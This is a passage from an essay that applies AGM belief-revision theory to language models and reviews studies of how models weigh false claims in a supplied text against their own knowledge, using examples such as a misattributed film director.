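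A simpler rule would keep q whenever q is more entrenched than p itself, but it fails in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a scholar who believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief without the other, and the rule makes this impossible for at least one of them.

### Ben's address and Cleopatra's children

Suppose Ben also works at the firm, and the model has inferred that he lives in Paris. Under ordering 2, it should now infer that he lives in Lyon. Under ordering 1, it is less clear what the model should believe about Ben. It gives up the belief that *all* staff live near the office, but that belief implied that all staff *except Ana* do, and the model could keep this weaker belief if it is entrenched enough.

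The answer should depend on why the model believes what it does about Ben. AGM doesn't record this directly, because K treats a belief and its consequences alike. Some logicians therefore work with a *belief base*, which lists only the beliefs a reasoner holds independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy. They also both believe that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob thinks she will vote for it if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob now expects her not to.

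A belief base also avoids the consequences of AGM's most disputed postulate, *Recovery*, under which a reasoner who removes a belief and then adds it back regains every belief lost with it. Suppose you read that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learn that the book is a novel and stop believing that she had any children. If a reliable source later tells you that she had a child, Recovery requires you to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, though your only evidence for them was the novel. With a belief base that lists only the son and the daughter, neither belief would return.

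A language model often can't tell whether it is in Abe's position or Bob's, because training leaves it with many beliefs but not the reasons for them. One example is its belief about the drug whose only trial a journal retracted.

### Accepting a claim only sometimes

The success postulate requires a reasoner to accept every new claim, however unlikely. Freund and Lehmann call this "obviously not the right one in every situation" and say that AGM assumes the reasoner has good reason to prefer the new claim to the old beliefs. The theory therefore applies only after the reader has decided whether to trust the document.

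One could try to save the postulate by changing what the model learns. Friedman and Halpern suggest treating an unreliable sensor's reading as the observation and inferring the state of the world from it. Similarly, a model can be certain that the document gives Ana's home as Lyon but unsure whether she lives there. But people don't usually apply AGM this way. Camargo (2026) points out in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* that the revised beliefs include the claim itself, not the fact that somebody reported it.

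The alternative is *non-prioritised revision*, in which a new claim doesn't automatically take priority over old beliefs. In *semi-revision*, the reasoner accepts a conflicting claim only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts. Makinson's *screened revision* protects a core of beliefs and rejects any claim inconsistent with them. In *selective revision*, the reasoner may accept part of a claim. If the document says that Ana has lived in Lyon since 1890, the model could reject the date and still believe that she lives in Lyon.

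These methods still treat acceptance as yes or no, so they can't represent a model that is 70% sure of Lyon. They also need a standard for deciding which claims to accept. Probability can provide one, and the following example also uses it to choose which old beliefs to give up.

| What is wrong | Prior | Chance that Ana then lives in Lyon | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana doesn't work at the firm | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.0006 | 13% |
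| The firm isn't in Paris | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.0030 | 65% |
| Some staff live elsewhere, and Ana is one of them | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0010 | 22% |

If at most one of these is the case, the model's prior for Lyon is the sum of the products, 0.0046. The document therefore needs a likelihood ratio of about 216 to make Lyon as likely as not. With a ratio of 2,000, the model should be about 90% sure of Lyon. If Lyon is correct, the last column gives the probability that each old belief is the mistaken one. The same calculation therefore determines both how much to trust the document and which belief to give up, whereas AGM does not determine whether to trust the document and relies on the ordering to choose what to give up.

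### What counts as a minimal change

In the table, the belief about where staff live is initially the most likely of the three to be wrong about Ana. But after reading the document, the model should doubt its belief about the firm's address most, because while many people live outside the city where they work, few live as far away as Lyon is from Paris.

Entrenchment can produce the same pattern. A model might readily give up "staff all live where the firm is" but be very reluctant to give up "if Ana lives in Lyon, staff all live where the firm is". Under the contraction rule, it could then keep the belief about staff and drop the more entrenched belief about the address. Rott, in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, proves that such cases are common in AGM, although its supporters often summarise it as giving up the least entrenched beliefs. He faults this summary, not the theory. I think he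 is right, because the table shows a good reason for keeping the less entrenched belief.

Rott also challenges the idea that a rational revision changes as little as possible. Suppose one reader concludes that Ana lives in Lyon and still works at the firm. Another forgets everything and believes only that she lives in Lyon, along with what follows from that. Neither reader's changes include all of the other's, even though the second reader seems to have changed far more. The first gained the belief "Ana lives in Lyon and works at the firm", which the second did not, and the second lost the belief "if Ana lives in Lyon, she works at the firm", which both had held and the first kept. Rott proves that for any two different ways of accepting a claim that contradicts one's beliefs, neither set of changes contains the other.

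A reasoner that counts only losses, and so keeps as many old beliefs as possible, ends up with an opinion about everything. If it believes that Ana doesn't live in Lyon, it is also committed to "if she lives in Lyon, she owns a bicycle" and to "if she lives in Lyon, she doesn't own a bicycle", since both follow trivially. Keeping as many old beliefs as possible means keeping one of these, so once the reasoner accepts that Ana lives in Lyon, it must have an opinion about whether she owns a bicycle. The same happens with every other question. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson knew about this problem and rejected that kind of minimal change.

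A reasoner can satisfy all the postulates and still forget everything it knows, including the capital of Hungary, whenever it accepts a claim that contradicts its beliefs. Some logicians have added conditions that divide K into parts with no shared vocabulary and protect beliefs unrelated to the new claim. Such a condition would preserve the belief about Hungary's capital, but it wouldn't help the reasoner decide whether to give up its belief about Ana's job or the one about the firm's address.

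### One revision after another

AGM specifies what a reasoner with a given ordering should believe after one new claim. The reasoner needs a new ordering when another document arrives, and AGM doesn't specify what that ordering should be.

Craig Boutilier's method changes the ordering as little as possible, but Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl showed that it can make you give up a belief unrelated to what you have just learned. In their example, you see a strange animal and take it to be a bird. Looking closer, you see that it is red. An expert then tells you that it is a mammal, not a bird. By Boutilier's method, you would also stop believing that it is red.

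The problem with this method is that it accepts each new claim as weakly as it can, so you give up your most recent beliefs first. Camargo defends an alternative that makes every possibility that fits the new claim more plausible than every possibility that contradicts it, and keeps the ordering within each group. With this method you still believe that the animal is red. But you also hold each new claim very firmly, even if its source is unreliable. Methods between these extremes let you choose how firmly to hold the claim, so you again have to decide how far to trust the source.

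Hearing a claim confirmed can affect which beliefs a reasoner later gives up, even if she already believed the claim. Friedman and Halpern describe someone who believes both p and q, but q more strongly. If she learns that they can't both be true, she gives up p. If somebody had first confirmed p, she might have given up q instead. A theory that tracks only which claims she believes can't account for this difference, because the confirmation wouldn't have changed what she believed at the time.

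### What entrenchment could mean in a model

To apply this theory to a language model, researchers need to find something in the model that could serve as the ordering. The easiest candidate to measure is how often a statement appears in the training text.

Lau, ter Hofstede and Bruza's *Applying Maxi-adjustment to Adaptive Information Filtering Agents* bases entrenchment on frequency in an early design for a program that filters web pages. In its example, a user has judged five pages relevant and five irrelevant. "Business" appears in all five relevant pages and no irrelevant ones, so the belief that the user wants pages about business gets a rank of 0.856. "System" appears twice in each group and gets no rank. Frequency makes sense here because the beliefs are about what the user likes, and the counts come from the user's own choices.

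How often a statement appears in training text mostly reflects how much people write about its subject. Ranking beliefs by frequency also breaks the condition that a consequence must be at least as entrenched as what it follows from. "The firm is in Paris" may appear thousands of times and "the firm is in Europe" never, yet anyone who gives up the second statement has to give up the first. People also seldom write down general truths that everyone takes for granted, and they may repeat a popular mistake many times. So even if models hold on to famous facts more firmly, that isn't a good reason to keep them.

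Confidence is a better candidate, since a consequence is never less probable than what it follows from. But probability violates another of the conditions, that "p and q" is as entrenched as the weaker of the two. If p and q are independent and each has a probability of 0.9, the probability that both are true is only 0.81. A model's probabilities therefore can't serve directly as its entrenchment ordering. I don't think this matters much, because the calculation about Ana didn't need such an ordering.

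Gärdenfors himself had explanatory power in mind, and thought a reasoner should usually keep a law of nature and give up a single observation. W. V. Quine similarly described knowledge as a web with logic and general science near the centre and particular observations at the edge. Kim and Thorne illustrate this with Uranus, whose orbit didn't match the predictions of Newton's laws. Astronomers kept the laws and supposed that there was another planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune. When Mercury's orbit didn't fit either, they looked for another planet again, but this time Newton's theory was wrong. A theory's explanatory power is a reason to look hard for the error elsewhere, but the theory may still be wrong.

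### Do models protect general knowledge?

Kim and Thorne tested nine models, all now old, on 1,709 conflicts between a general fact and an observation. For example, the fact that sharks live in oceans conflicts with "I observed a shark living in a freshwater lake". In one task, the models chose between an explanation that denied the fact and one that appealed to special circumstances or a mistaken observation. In a second, they were given the fact and a statement that there were no such circumstances or mistakes, and chose which of the two to revise. In a third, they wrote their own conclusion. The table shows how often five of the models kept the general fact, as a percentage of their answers.

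| Model | Choosing an explanation | Choosing what to revise | Writing a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.5 | 15.6 | 32.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.7 | 23.2 | 15.0 |
| Phi-2 | 90.9 | 62.0 | 17.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 83.1 | 7.1 | 9.9 |

The first two tasks offer nearly the same choice, so a model with a stable ordering should do about as well on both, but GPT-4 reversed its preference. The wording may explain much of this. In one item of the second task, the options were "the moon is the celestial object that is closest to the Earth" and a statement that no extraordinary asteroids or comets were passing by. A model could pick the first just because it contradicts the observation more openly. But three of the five people who did this task protected the general fact more than half the time, and the other two still did so more often than the GPT models.

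Protecting the fact isn't always right, either. One model was told that cardboard is always nonmagnetic and that someone had observed magnetic cardboard. It concluded that not all cardboard is nonmagnetic, which is correct for a reader who accepts the observation. The models also tended to explain an observation by special circumstances rather than call it mistaken, so they behaved somewhat as if the success postulate applied to whatever the prompt contained.

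Newer models can also accept a claim in context without drawing its consequences, as several did in the 2026 tests by Sadhu and colleagues. For example, a model might repeat that Ana lives in Lyon but suggest the Paris metro when asked how she gets to work.

### Changing the weights, or only the conversation

Kim and Thorne also trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on sentences that contradicted what it knew. Training on direct denials overturned general scientific facts about as easily as particular ones, and a little faster at first. Training on contrary observations left the general facts in place. This may be because general facts were more resistant to change, but the training may also just not have linked the observations to them. As Kim and Thorne acknowledge, earlier work had found that changing one fact in a model often doesn't change what the model says about its consequences.

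Reading the document about Ana doesn't change a model's weights, so nothing in them is contracted. The model's beliefs during the conversation depend on its weights and on everything it has read so far. Daniel Lehmann's 1995 theory of repeated revision works much like this on Friedman and Halpern's reading, in which the reasoner's state is the whole sequence of claims it has received and its beliefs are a function of that sequence.

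This could make repeated revision easier for a language model than for a person. If all the documents are still in its context, the model doesn't need to have stored the right ordering after each one. It can reread the remark about the red animal after learning that the animal is a mammal, and see that the colour never depended on its being a bird. If a developer trains the model on the documents one after another, only their combined effect on the weights remains, and the model can't check which belief depended on which document.

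## A film credited to the wrong director: what reading-comprehension training teaches

Gus Trikonis directed the film *Supercock*. Suppose a language model reads the sentence "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" and then has to say who directed the film. The sentence has no author, date or supporting detail, so it is about the weakest testimony a document can contain.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence like this before each of 450 questions, most of them about films, books and similar works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. DeepSeek V3 did so about 96% of the time and Llama 4 Maverick about 85%. One sentence that Llama rejected named an Assyrian king as the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

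In a second version, each model first answered without any document, and its answer stayed in the conversation. The next message began "New source disagrees" and then gave the false sentence and the question again. Claude switched to the false answer 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. GPT-5.5 switched less often on well-known subjects, with a rate of 71.0% for those with the most Wikipedia readers and 94.6% for those with the fewest. When a single message instead told GPT-5.5 what it had answered before, it adopted the false answer 98.2% of the time and gave up right answers as readily as wrong ones.

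This is a preprint by one independent researcher. Its discussion gives GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts as 94.6%, but its results give that as the rate for obscure ones. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly and Claude 52%, so the models often had no correct belief for the sentence to overturn.

For an obscure film, following the sentence can even be right. Suppose a model gives Trikonis a probability of 0.6 and spreads the other 0.4 evenly over 1,000 directors. If such sentences are right 90% of the time and their errors are spread just as evenly, the odds after reading are

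(0.0004 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.0001) = 6 to 1

in favour of Nutter. For *The Dark Knight*, a model might give Christopher Nolan 0.999, and the same calculation leaves Nutter at about 1 to 111. An ideal reader would therefore follow the sentence about one film and reject it about the other. Yet in the first version of the experiment, Claude and GPT-5.5 both followed 98.7% of the false sentences even in the most widely read third of the subjects. That looks like credulity by default, and unlike the natural credulity that Reid attributed to children, a model's must come from its training.

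### Exercises that reward the passage

One possible cause is reading-comprehension training. For SQuAD, a well-known dataset from 2016, paid workers read paragraphs from Wikipedia and wrote questions whose answers were stretches of the text. A program scores a point by returning the right stretch, so if the paragraph gives a wrong date, the program has to return that date to score. A later version added questions that the paragraph can't answer, but it still tests only whether a program can tell if the paragraph contains an answer, not whether the answer is true. Developers who reward answers for being grounded in retrieved text use much the same standard.

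A short calculation shows what a model should learn from such exercises. Consider the examples where its memory and the passage disagree, and let *q* be the share of them in which the passage's answer earns the reward. If the model gives the passage's answer a probability *p*, its average training loss on these examples is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = q. If the passage always wins, q is 1, and the best policy is to copy the passage however sure the model was beforehand. Nor does the model gain anything by attending to who wrote the passage, because that never affects the reward. If the passages are sometimes useless, q is lower, and the model should learn to rely on them less.

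Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, found this pattern in T5, an older model from Google. They trained copies of it on questions paired with passages from searches of varying quality, then tested them on passages in which they had replaced the right answer with another name. In one, the United States declared war on Taiwan, instead of Germany, on 6 April 1917. The more often the training passages had contained the right answer, the less often the model answered from memory.

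Longpre and colleagues then added altered passages to the training data, equal to a quarter of the original set, with the altered answer marked as correct. Among the model's answers that matched either its memory or the altered text, the share from memory fell from 29.5% to 2.6% on questions it had trained on. They regarded "Germany" as the failure because they wanted models that could keep up when facts change. But this training rewards a model equally for accepting a correction and accepting a falsehood, so it can't teach the model to tell them apart.

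### The stubborn model and the compliant one

Before the extra training, T5 still gave its remembered answer on altered passages up to 20% of the time when it had trained on a general set of questions, and up to 75% when it had trained on questions about news. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie and colleagues, 2024) reported nearly the opposite. According to Jeripity Venkata, its models followed a single contrary passage about 96% of the time.

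He attributes the difference to coherence. Longpre and colleagues swapped only a name, so the rest of the passage still fitted Germany. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages that were written to support the false answer and contained no such clue. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) adds that Xie's models resisted the false answer when the evidence was mixed, especially on popular facts.

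Coherence can't be the whole explanation, since Jeripity Venkata's own sentences had no supporting detail and the newer models followed nearly all of them. Repeated training on the same questions also explains much of the older result. T5 relied on memory most for questions it had already been trained on with the original answer. On test questions whose answers never appeared in its training set, the share from memory was only 1.5%, even without the altered examples. On familiar questions, the share also rose with model size, from under 15% in a version with 60 million weights to at least 50% in one with 11 billion.

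In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared short and long falsehoods within the same models. One short falsehood was "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball". The long version added that he had joined the NBA and won praise for his play. They also compared *base* models, which are trained only to predict text, with versions given *instruction tuning*, which is further training on example requests and good replies. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model followed the falsehood.

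| Model | Short, base | Short, tuned | Long, base | Long, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuned models are sceptical of bare assertions but not of well-written ones. However, the long passages also repeated the false answer three to five times. They ended with a question and the start of an answer, while the short ones ended in an unfinished sentence for the model to complete. Repetition or the question format might explain part of the gap. The format could also help explain why these tuned models rejected most bare falsehoods while Claude and GPT-5.5 accepted nearly all of those they were given, although the commercial models are far larger and were trained differently.

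### Evidence against a simple origin

The table is awkward for the idea that reading exercises created the deference. The base models already followed 98 to 100% of the long falsehoods, before any instruction tuning. Ordinary text prediction could have taught them to. Documents mostly agree with themselves, so a name in the first sentence is an excellent guide to the name in the fifth, whatever the truth. (Text from the internet also includes plenty of school exercises with their answers.)

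Instruction tuning then reduced the models' deference to short falsehoods by 41 to 50 percentage points. It seems to have adjusted a mechanism the models already had, since largely the same attention heads (components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones) mattered before and after tuning. Suppressing the five heads that contributed most to following the text lowered the base models' rate of deference by 31 to 83 points.

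Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tuned Llama, Mistral and Pythia models on three general collections of instructions and measured repeatedly during training how often the models followed a text that contradicted their memory. The rate rose at first, as expected, then fell while scores on standard tests kept improving. The fall remained after the researchers removed any overlap between the training data and the tested facts, so it didn't depend on the models memorising those facts. It also occurred when they trained only on examples that came with a text.

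Goyal and colleagues explain this by dividing the training examples that include a text into two kinds. Some can be answered only from the text, such as a question about the total on a customer's invoice. In others, the text repeats what the model already knows, such as an article about *The Dark Knight* with a question about who directed it. Early in training, the model makes its worst errors on the first kind, so it learns to attend to the text. Once it does well on those, it can still improve on the second kind by using its memory, and its attention moves away from the text.

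If they are right, the simple hypothesis needs correcting, because an exercise teaches deference only if the passage supplies an answer that the model's memory doesn't. A large model can answer many questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from memory, so these reward recall as much as reading. Passages with invented or altered facts should teach deference best. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) recommends training on such passages so that a model will rely on retrieved evidence over its memory. But Goyal and colleagues found that altered question-and-answer examples increased reliance on the text only in similar tasks, so the habit may not generalize far.

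Other experiments support the corrected version. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) varied the number of training documents relevant to the question from none to eight, keeping the task, the model and the amount of text fixed. Qwen3 models trained with a larger number of relevant documents did better when a document supported the right answer, but worse when it supported a wrong one or when there was no document. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, similarly found that models trained with supplied texts stored and used less knowledge of their own. Chen and colleagues (2025) studied repetition and inconsistency in training data. According to Jeripity Venkata's summary, models came to rely on memory for facts they were confident about and on the text for new ones.

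Training can also make the habit depend on a cue. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that tuned models used supplied text less well when it arrived in the chat format that products use. Few instructions in the three tuning sets they examined depended on a text, which could have taught the models to neglect what users supply. In the 2024 version of the paper, the researchers added a special token to the instructions that depended on a text, and the tuned models then paid more attention to the text when that token appeared.

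Establishing what causes deference in a given model would require varying the training and holding everything else fixed. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* points out that studies of knowledge conflicts usually estimate a model's prior instead of setting it. A researcher could set it by teaching a base model invented facts, some ten times and others a thousand times, and then training three copies of that model on the same questions. The first copy would always be rewarded for giving the passage's answer, even when it contradicted a fact the model had learned. The second would be rewarded for giving the learned fact, and the third would train without passages. If the first copy deferred to passages on new subjects more than the base model did, and the other two didn't, the reward for copying would be the cause.

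The experiments with T5 and Qwen3 come close to this comparison for small models. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can run it on Claude or GPT-5.5, because it requires versions of the model from before and after each stage of training. For the same reason, it remains unclear whether rewards for following hints explain why small models accepted exam answers attributed to a dog.

### A question about the film or about the sentence

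The models may not have believed that Nutter directed the film. A pupil who reads "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" on a worksheet and is then asked who directed the film will probably write "David Nutter", even if they know otherwise, because they take the question to be about the worksheet.

Jeripity Venkata tested the effect of the prompt's wording on 100 of his questions. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, they all followed the false sentence essentially every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6%, Gemini 11.8%, Llama 50.6% and DeepSeek 70.8%. So the first three models could still retrieve their own answers when the document contained a false one.

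Let *t* be the probability that a model takes the original question to be about the text, and *b* the probability that it would give the false answer if it took the question to be about the world. The rate of following is then

F = t + (1 − t) × b.

If telling a model to use its own knowledge reduces t to 0 and leaves b unchanged, then b is 0.061 for GPT-5.5. Its F was 0.984 with the plain question, so t would be about 0.98, and nearly all of its apparent credulity would come from how it interpreted the question. For Llama, t would be only about 0.69.

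But besides clarifying the question, the instruction warned the models that the document might contain errors, which is an undercutting defeater, and told them not to use it. Both could lower b. A model that fully believed the sentence when asked the plain question, with t = 0 and b = 0.984, might also drop it after such a warning. These results therefore show that the models could set the sentence aside, but not that they disbelieved it before the instruction.

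Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) provide a better test in *Task Matters*. They first recorded which of two answers a model consistently endorsed, then used the same conflict in tasks that called for different sources. In one, the model had to answer from the passage alone. In another, it had to ignore everything in the prompt and answer from its own belief, with no warning about errors. If the model followed a text only because of how it understood the task, the second instruction should have made the passage irrelevant.

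On the own-belief task, GPT-5.2 chose its earlier answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly. The passage thus influenced what the model offered as its own view, and a plausible passage did so much more, as it should if the model was treating the text as evidence. Firmer instructions made little difference in a small model, Mistral-7B. When a passage plausibly contradicted its earlier answer, it kept that answer 19% of the time if told to "try" to use its own knowledge and 23% if told that it "MUST".

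This doesn't prove credulity either. The plausible passages came from real disagreements between sources, and the scoring counts the model's earlier answer as correct whether or not it is true. One question is about the most common occupation in Kodimunai, and the model's earlier answer is fishing. The contrary passage says that many residents work in computing, medicine, trade and other fields, but fishing could still be the most common job. Where a passage gives good evidence for another answer, a model that changes its answer has reasoned well but is marked wrong. It has still disobeyed an instruction to ignore the passage, but people also find it hard to disregard what they have just read.

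Memory interfered in the opposite direction too. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from the passage alone, it scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on ones that matched its beliefs. In a related test, GPT-4o had to compare answers with a reference answer without checking the facts. One question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. GPT-4o rejected a response that also said yes, because the response recommended sandpaper and motor oil. A model that kept questions about the text fully separate from questions about the world would make neither mistake.

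So the rival reading probably explains much of what GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini did with one bare sentence, and much less of what GPT-5.2 did with a plausible passage. A direct test would ask for the truth without favouring a source, for instance by telling the model that an encyclopedia needs the film's real director. Sun and colleagues came close with a task that required models to combine their own knowledge with a possibly unreliable text, but they counted a response as correct only if it gave both answers, so the score doesn't show which answer a model would give if it had to choose.

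### A habit that works where it is used

Suppose that training did produce a habit of believing the supplied text. The habit isn't necessarily bad just because the exercises never rewarded truth as such. On the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory, *reliabilism*, a belief is justified if it results from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. The habit can meet this standard if the supplied texts are mostly accurate.

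The experiment with altered passages offers some support, since deference helped when the passages were right and the model knew little. After T5 had learned to accept altered answers, such as Taiwan as America's enemy, its accuracy on unaltered passages with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%. On a separate set of news questions, accuracy rose from 21.4% to 25.8%. On the questions it had trained on, where its memory was strong, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 64.9%.

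Whether the habit is reliable "where it is used" depends on how one describes the place. Suppose a product encounters 1,000 conflicts between a page and the model's memory, 900 in a library that experts maintain and 100 on the open web. The page is right in 98% of the library conflicts and 40% of the web conflicts. A model that always follows the page is right 922 times, which sounds reliable, but it is wrong in 60% of the web conflicts. If its memory is right in half of the web conflicts, it would be right 932 times by following the page in the library and its memory on the web.

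The overall gain is small because the web is a small part of the mixture. If half the conflicts came from the web, the same two policies would be right 690 and 740 times. *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) points out that constant reliance on supplied text suits high-quality sources but not sources of varying quality.

BonJour objected to reliabilism with the example of a clairvoyant whose visions are reliable although he has no reason to think so. A model is in a similar position if it accepts what it reads in a good library only because it accepts everything it reads. Its answers are mostly right, and a user who knows the library may sensibly rely on them. An ideal reasoner using the same library would give most of the same answers, so accuracy there can't distinguish the two. Their answers would differ if the same page came from an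 unknown website, or if a library page named the wrong director for *The Dark Knight*.
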